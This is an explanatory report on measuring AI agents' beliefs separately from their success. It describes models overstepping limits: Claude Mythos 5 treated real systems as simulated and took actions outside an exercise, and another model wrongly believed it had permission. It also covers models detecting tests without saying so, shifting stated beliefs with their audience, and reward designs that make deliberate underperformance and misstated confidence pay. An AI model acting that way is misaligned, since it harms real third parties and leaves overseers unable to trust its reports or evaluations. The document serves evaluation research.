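In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated throughout nearly 1,900 actions. Anthropic showed each result the model had received to separate copies of it, without the rest of the session. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In the original session, the model's written reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of cases, described it as simulated in 72%, and did not address whether it was real in 27%.

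Some of that difference is reasonable, because the copies hadn't seen the instructions. Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees clues that are each five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the clues are independent, the chance that its surroundings are real should rise to 5% after one clue, 56% after three and 97% after five. Good instructions can justify dismissing one odd detail, but not hundreds, unless we would expect a realistic simulation to copy them.

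Mythos 5's answers moved in the opposite direction. When Anthropic replayed the session and paused it to ask about real-world effects, up to 88% of the answers acknowledged them soon after the model had committed to its plan. The share fell to about 15% within 200 actions and later to almost zero, before partly recovering near the end. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that operators wouldn't read its answer (27%, compared with 13%). Its stated belief seems to have depended partly on its plan and its audience.

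A more accurate belief might not have been enough to keep Mythos 5 from acting outside the exercise. At one decision point, Anthropic edited the evidence to make the systems look more real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from following its original plan, though in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. In another replay, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to between 1% and 2% when asked why it was continuing. If the possible harm is a thousand times the gain, both estimates are far above the probability at which it should stop.

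The two other models Anthropic examined in depth made different mistakes. One, an unreleased research model, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. It read 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate copy read 66% that way. It eventually recognised a real company and stopped, but in reruns from that point it stopped only 5.5% of the time. It stopped every time when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, and never when the inserted statement was that the internet was simulated. Its belief about its surroundings therefore strongly affected whether it stopped.

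Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target company as real in 89% of its answers, but 75% of its answers also stated that it had permission to access the system. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it acted against the target (69% before and 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. An evaluator who scored only its belief about whether the company was real would have missed the more consequential error, its belief that it had permission.

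The models still operated the systems skilfully despite these errors, because software usually responds the same way whether or not it is part of an exercise. Mythos 5 wrote in five places that its next step would work in either case. An agent can ignore the difference between real and simulated systems if its only goal is to retrieve information, but not if it also has to avoid harming anyone.

The models' actual beliefs are less certain. In July, Anthropic reported that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise, but in September it said that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote. It had since used a tool that translates a network's activations into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's description indicated that they were real. These descriptions can be false, however, and Anthropic considers this evidence weak.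 A false belief about internet access also may not explain every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning but suggests that training may have contributed. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. If 99% of an agent's situations are simulated, it can put the chance of a simulation at 99% every time and be perfectly calibrated. It would be badly overconfident if it kept giving that estimate once most of its work was real.

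When Anthropic recreated one of the exercises in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. The two newer models took such actions only when their output described their surroundings as simulated. That description was correct, so the test can't show whether they would mistake real systems for simulations.

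### Telling tests from real use

An evaluator needs real cases as well as tests to measure how well calibrated a model is about whether it is being tested, because a model that calls everything a test will identify every test correctly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both kinds to classify, using records of its own earlier work. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of each group of tests correctly, but it also labelled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

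How often the model is correct when it labels a conversation a test depends on how common tests are. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests. About 95% of its "test" labels would be correct if half of all its conversations were tests, but only about 2% would be if one in 1,000 were. A model whose probabilities are calibrated on an even mixture would therefore greatly overestimate the chance of a test in ordinary use. The 5.38% error rate also comes from everyday conversations, and the rate could be much higher in real situations that resemble an exercise, as those in the Claude incidents did.

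In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models on 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They asked each model several yes-or-no questions about each record and scored the record by the share of answers that pointed to a test. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and among each company's models, the newest did best. But AUROC measures only how well the scores rank tests above real use, so a high value doesn't show that the scores are calibrated.

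The wording of the question also strongly affected the model's answers. On two sets of tests, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when asked about the motive for the conversation, but did so at least 89% of the time when asked where the conversation came from, so it is hard to say what single probability the model assigned to being tested.

Models also rarely say when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the activations of six open models clearly separated test prompts from real ones, yet over 93% of their responses showed no sign of this awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites a similar gap in work by the UK AI Security Institute, where Claude Opus 4.6 identified 80% of tests but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Even when a model detects a test, it may not behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness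 Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that detection and changes in behaviour can diverge substantially across the 37 open models it covers.

A model may suspect it is being tested because of the task or because of the software around it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates these causes by running real coding tasks from the institute's own work in a test environment as well. If a model becomes more suspicious of the same task there, the environment must be revealing the test. But nobody uses models for some of the most dangerous tasks yet, so evaluators have no real cases with which to check whether a model's suspicion of those tasks is calibrated.

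## How to test goal achievement and belief accuracy separately

An agent can succeed with inaccurate beliefs or fail to act on accurate ones, so an evaluation needs to measure both success and belief accuracy. The four possible results are success or failure with accurate or inaccurate beliefs.

| Goal achievement | Beliefs | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Accurate | The agent predicts and decides well on this task | Test it on new goals and rarer events |
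| Good | Inaccurate | The errors don't affect these choices, or two errors cancel | Change the goal or the stakes before relying on the agent elsewhere |
| Poor | Accurate | The agent plans badly or doesn't act on its beliefs | Improve its planning, since better information is unlikely to help |
| Poor | Inaccurate | The beliefs, the decisions or both are at fault | Supply the true facts and see whether results improve |

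Good goal achievement here means low regret over many attempts, since a single win can be luck. Regret is the gap between the agent's result and the best achievable result, so an agent that fails at a task nobody could complete has none.

### Splitting regret into two losses

Let V(a) be the average value of action a in the real environment. Write a\* for the best action, a for the action the agent took, and b for the action that would be best if the agent's beliefs were true. Adding and subtracting V(b) gives

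V(a\*) − V(a) = [V(a\*) − V(b)] + [V(b) − V(a)],

or regret = belief loss + action loss. The belief loss is what the agent would lose by acting on its beliefs. It can't be negative, because no action beats a\*. The action loss is what the agent loses by doing something else instead, and it is negative if the agent does better by ignoring its beliefs.

The table applies this to courier robots that choose between a bridge and a road. The bridge has a true closure probability of 0.1, which makes its average travel time 13 minutes, while the road takes 20 minutes.

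| Believed chance of closure | Route the belief favours | Route taken | Belief loss | Action loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Bridge | Bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Road | Road | 7 min | 0 | 7 min |
| 0.1 | Bridge | Road | 0 | 7 min | 7 min |
| 0.35 | Road | Bridge | 7 min | −7 min | 0 |

The robot that believes 0.35 expects the bridge to take 20.5 minutes, so it should prefer the road. It takes the bridge anyway, and its two errors cancel. On a test of delivery times, it would get the same perfect mark as the robot that believes 0.1. An evaluator should therefore report the two losses separately, along with how often the agent's action differs from the one its beliefs favour.

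The belief loss covers only the current decision. A robot that puts the probability at 0.02 has no belief loss in this decision, but the same belief would make each trip a minute longer if the robot could phone ahead. The evaluator therefore also needs to score the beliefs directly.

The belief-action gap that Okcu and colleagues measured depends on the agent's beliefs instead of the real environment. The gap is half a minute for the robot that believes 0.35, because the robot expects the bridge to take 20.5 minutes and the road 20. This gap shows that the robot is inconsistent, while the action loss of −7 minutes measures the effect of that inconsistency on its deliveries.

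The best action a\* should be chosen using only the evidence the agent had. If a wind report would save the courier a minute per trip, that minute is the value of the missing information and belongs in a separate column.

### Step 1: Choose tasks with a recoverable truth

The evaluator has to find out what was true when the agent acted, even if only afterwards. Games and simulations make this easy. In the hidden-piece chess study, the program logged every secret transfer of royal status, so Joshi could score each stated probability after the game.

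It also helps to know how predictable the truth was. Joshi compared a predictor that could read the game's internal state with one that had only public information. Given that a transfer had happened, the public predictor's top three guesses included the new royal piece 83% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a naive method. But the timing of transfers was close to random, and access to the internal state barely helped to predict it. Without this comparison, an evaluator might blame a model for failing to predict something that was nearly random. Joshi could make the comparison because the opponent was a program with readable rules, so the method can't be used with human opponents or most commercial models.

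This control makes the test less realistic, and Joshi offers no evidence that results from the game carry over to real work. Questions about real events avoid this problem but take time to resolve. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, waits 50 days before adding a new system to its main leaderboard.

### Step 2: Ask for beliefs apart from actions

Asking an agent for a probability in the same reply as its action, as Joshi did, may change the action. If evaluators ask in a separate copy of the conversation instead, the answer may not match the belief behind the action. Joshi cites another study in which asking again about a frozen game state changed the answer 34.8% of the time, so evaluators should ask several times and average the answers.

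Evaluators can test whether asking an agent about its beliefs changes its behaviour by running the task with and without the question. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 50% to 45%, they need roughly 1,600 attempts of each kind.

Asking an agent for its beliefs outside the task takes less work but can give misleading results. When Joshi showed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite isolated positions, 89% of its replies contained both a valid move and a valid set of probabilities, but only 61% did in real games. For another model, the rates were 54% and 12%.

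### Step 3: Compare the scores with matched baselines

A Brier score means little without an uninformed forecaster's score on the same questions. In the chess study, the natural baseline gives every piece an equal chance. For an agent's confidence in its own success, it is the base rate of success, but other simple clues may also be predictive. In recorded attempts at household tasks, Hathidara found that a predictor using only the step number and output length had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the trained agent's stated confidence.

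If the evaluator gives the agent a good forecast, the baseline should be that forecast. ForecastBench takes half of its questions from forecasting platforms and shows each forecaster the platform's estimate from ten days before the deadline. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous forum writer, calculates what a forecaster would score by submitting that estimate unchanged. On the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100, copying the estimate earned 70.9. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the platform's estimate, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

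Small margins are normal in such comparisons. *Foresight Arena* (2026) shows that an agent's advantage over a well-calibrated market is its extra informativeness minus its miscalibration, and estimates that this advantage is likely to be only 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier score. The two best entries that Dominus examined were ahead by 0.022 and 0.017.

A score can also change because the pool of questions changes. The index for ForecastBench's human experts fell by 4.7 points over four months in 2026, even though they had made all their forecasts in 2024. The newer questions were harder, and the index rescales every score to the whole pool.

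### Step 4: Find the best response to the agent's beliefs

The evaluator now works out which action the agent's beliefs favour and calculates both losses. This takes one line of arithmetic for a choice between two routes, but a long task requires solving the whole planning problem with the agent's model in place of the real one. Describing even the small environment with 20 states and five actions takes 1,900 probabilities, too many to ask an agent to state. The split is therefore practical mainly for decisions that depend on a few unknowns.

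If an agent rounds the belief it reports, the calculation can show errors the agent didn't make. A courier that believes 0.33 should take the bridge, but if it rounds its answer to 0.35, the calculation shows a belief loss of 7 minutes and an action loss of −7. Rounding could also explain the cancelling errors in the earlier table. When a belief is close to a decision threshold, the tester needs to ask about it several times or test a second decision with a different threshold.

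The calculation also assumes that the agent accepted its assigned goal, since a difference in goals can look like an action loss.

### Step 5: Supply the true facts

If wrong beliefs cause the regret, telling the agent the truth should reduce it. A courier that takes the road because it believes the rate is 0.5 will switch to the bridge when it learns that the rate is 0.1. A courier that already believed the rate was 0.1 and took the road anyway will probably keep taking it.

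Giving an agent true facts can also make its results worse, which reveals a flaw in how it decides. Suppose the real closure rate is 0.3, so the bridge averages 19 minutes and is slightly faster than the road. An overcautious courier takes the bridge only if it believes the rate is below 0.25. While it wrongly believes the rate is 0.2, it takes the bridge, which is the right choice. Once it learns the true rate, it switches to the road and loses an average of one minute a trip.

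This step takes little effort, but the agent may treat the new fact as a hint about what the evaluator wants. To check, the evaluator can give other copies of the agent a false figure, such as 0.6. A copy that uses the figure should take the road.

ForecastBench runs a similar comparison on beliefs alone by giving its own baseline models the same questions with and without the platform's estimate. Dominus found that seeing the estimate improved scores by a median of 15.7 points. But the models still reached only 68.1, less than they would have scored by copying the estimate.

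### Step 6: Change the task but not the beliefs

The last step is to look for errors that the original task didn't reveal. Suppose the courier robot can spend 5 minutes booking a boat that will take it across without delay if the bridge is closed. With a booking, the crossing always takes 15 minutes. Booking isn't worthwhile at the true closure rate, because the crossing averages 13 minutes without it. A robot that believes the closure rate is 0.35 will book the boat, since it expects to take 20.5 minutes otherwise, and will lose 2 minutes a trip on average.

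With a language model, the evaluator can save the conversation just before the decision and change only the payoffs in each copy. Each extra version requires another run, so it makes sense to choose payoffs whose thresholds lie on both sides of the stated belief. The evaluator should also ask for the belief again in each version, because the new payoffs may alter it. For example, a courier suddenly offered a boat might reasonably infer that the bridge closes often. Even many versions provide no evidence about distinctions that none of them tests, and Nayebi's theorems have the same limit.

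### Benchmarks that report both sides

Prophet Arena reports the quality of a model's forecasts alongside the money they would have earned. It gives every model the same news and the same prices from Kalshi, a prediction market, and prompts it for probabilities (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-as-a-Prophet*). A program then bets a dollar on each yes-or-no question, choosing the side with the higher ratio of the model's probability to the price. The paper's table covers 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025.

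| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Return on $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.94 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.81 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.90 |

The rankings depend on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest calibration error of the five models but only the third-best Brier score. The market had the highest calibration error in the table but a better Brier score than every model except GPT-5. None of the forecasts made money.

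Returns and Brier scores can disagree because this betting rule depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the price. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and each side of the bet costs 50 cents. With a forecast of 0.9, the program bets on the event and gets back an average of $1.20 for each dollar bet. With a forecast of 0.49, it bets against the event and gets back an average of 80 cents. But the forecast of 0.49 has a better expected Brier score (0.25, compared with 0.33).

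Because the program places the bets, the returns measure how much someone could earn by following a model's beliefs, but not how the model itself would act. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) tests the effect of actions separately by keeping the forecaster fixed and changing only the rules for trading on its forecasts. Better rules for choosing bets, setting their size and limiting risk improved results materially, though the sample was small. In KellyBench, the football-betting test, the models placed their own bets. Comparing their returns with what a fixed rule would have earned from the same models' probabilities would estimate action loss.

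AI forecasters have improved since those Prophet Arena results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the comparison relied on human forecasts from 2024, a limitation the institute had acknowledged. A newer contest between people and AI systems also ended almost level. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance.

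These contests measure only beliefs, mostly about events that the forecaster can't influence. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, among the remaining challenges. An agent's world model consists largely of conditional forecasts about its own actions, so a high score on ordinary questions leaves much of it untested.

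Some knowledge tests report both accuracy and calibration. Joshi cites one, ConfidenceBench, in which the most accurate of 15 models was not the best calibrated, and five scored worse than calibrated random guessing. But in such a test the model's only action is to answer, and its stated confidence is about that answer, so there is no separate decision that could differ from the belief.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and scores only behaviour. In its WorldTest design, an agent first explores a small world without a goal and can restart it at any time. The agent is told what kind of test will follow, but not the details. It then has to identify the hidden part of a picture from six options, notice when a rule changes, or reach a target arrangement. This makes it hard to succeed by learning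 a routine for one goal.

AutumnBench applies the design to 43 grid worlds, with one test of each kind in every world. People beat five leading models of 2025 in every world and on every kind of test. The comparison favored people, because their score on each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. But the models also explored differently: people restarted at least once in every world, while Claude Sonnet 4 never restarted in 31 of the 43. Some models identified evidence that contradicted the rules they had learned but still used those rules in their answers.

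WorldTest works even with agents that can't state their beliefs. It collects no probabilities, so it can't measure calibration, but comparing an agent's results across the kinds of test partly separates prediction from planning. An agent that identifies the hidden pictures but can't reach the target arrangement probably has a planning problem.

### The case for scoring only outcomes

Many evaluations don't measure agents' beliefs. Kaggle's Game Arena ranks models by their results in games such as chess and poker. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports that researchers judge trading agents largely by profits over hours to days.

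There are good reasons for this. Outcomes are easy to record, hard to dispute, and what users want. Belief scores depend on debatable choices, such as which of the agent's beliefs to score. Hathidara adds that a long task often has many valid solutions, so it may be unclear whether a given step is correct, even though the final outcome is clear.

Outcomes may be enough to judge an agent that will do exactly the task in the test, thousands of times, and can recover from its mistakes. They are less reliable when trials are few or conditions will change. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) ranks trading agents by profit, and OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano lost more than a program that traded at random, mainly because the random program traded less. Profit alone doesn't show whether the model's forecasts were poor or its bets were too large, which is why *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*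 (2026) recommends reporting forecast quality separately from returns.

Errors about rare events, such as the courier falling into the river, also take a long time to show up in outcomes. An evaluator who knows from other robots' records how often they fall can ask the courier one question, how likely it is to fall, and learn that it puts the chance at zero.

Speed, cost and error counts are even easier to measure than success, and can favour the wrong agent. When Joshi turned off extended reasoning in DeepSeek V4 Flash, all of its chess moves were legal and each game was about 28 times cheaper. But only 3.8% of its replies contained a usable statement of its beliefs. Joshi concludes that the model wasn't keeping track of the board. The model may instead have ignored the required format, but an evaluator who looked only at legality and cost would have had no reason to investigate.

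### What happens when developers train on belief scores

Belief scores become harder to trust once developers use them as training targets. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty when the forecaster can't influence the event, but an agent can influence its own success. Suppose it would succeed with probability p if it tried. It earns s points for success, plus 1 − (c − Y)² for its stated confidence c, where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If it tries and honestly states p, it expects

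ps + 1 − p(1 − p).

If the agent fails on purpose and states a 0% chance of success, it earns exactly 1. Trying is therefore better only if the reward for success, s, is greater than 1 − p, where p is the chance of success. On a task with a 10% chance of success, s must be above 0.9, or the agent does better by failing on purpose.

Small additions to the reward can also make honesty a losing strategy. In some versions of Hathidara's training, the agent earned a bonus of 0.1 × 4c(1 − c) for keeping its confidence away from 0 and 1. Adding this to the calibration reward moves the best answer from p to

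c = (2p + 0.4) / 2.8,

so an agent with a 5% chance of success does best by stating 18%. The two versions with this bonus ended with calibration errors of about 0.11, compared with 0.05 for the two that used a different bonus. The versions differed in other ways too, but the gap is in the direction that the formula predicts.

An agent can also improve its belief score by copying a forecast from its prompt, which the matched baseline in step 3 would detect. Or it can learn to state accurate probabilities without using them. Its belief score then improves while its action loss grows, because its choices no longer match the probabilities it states. This can't be detected from a belief score or a success rate alone.

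Developers can make the tests harder to game by keeping some measures out of training, especially choices with new payoffs. To do well on enough of these choices, an agent has to choose as if it had accurate probabilities, whatever probabilities it states. Held-out measures offer little protection against an agent that recognises the evaluation and chooses differently in real use.
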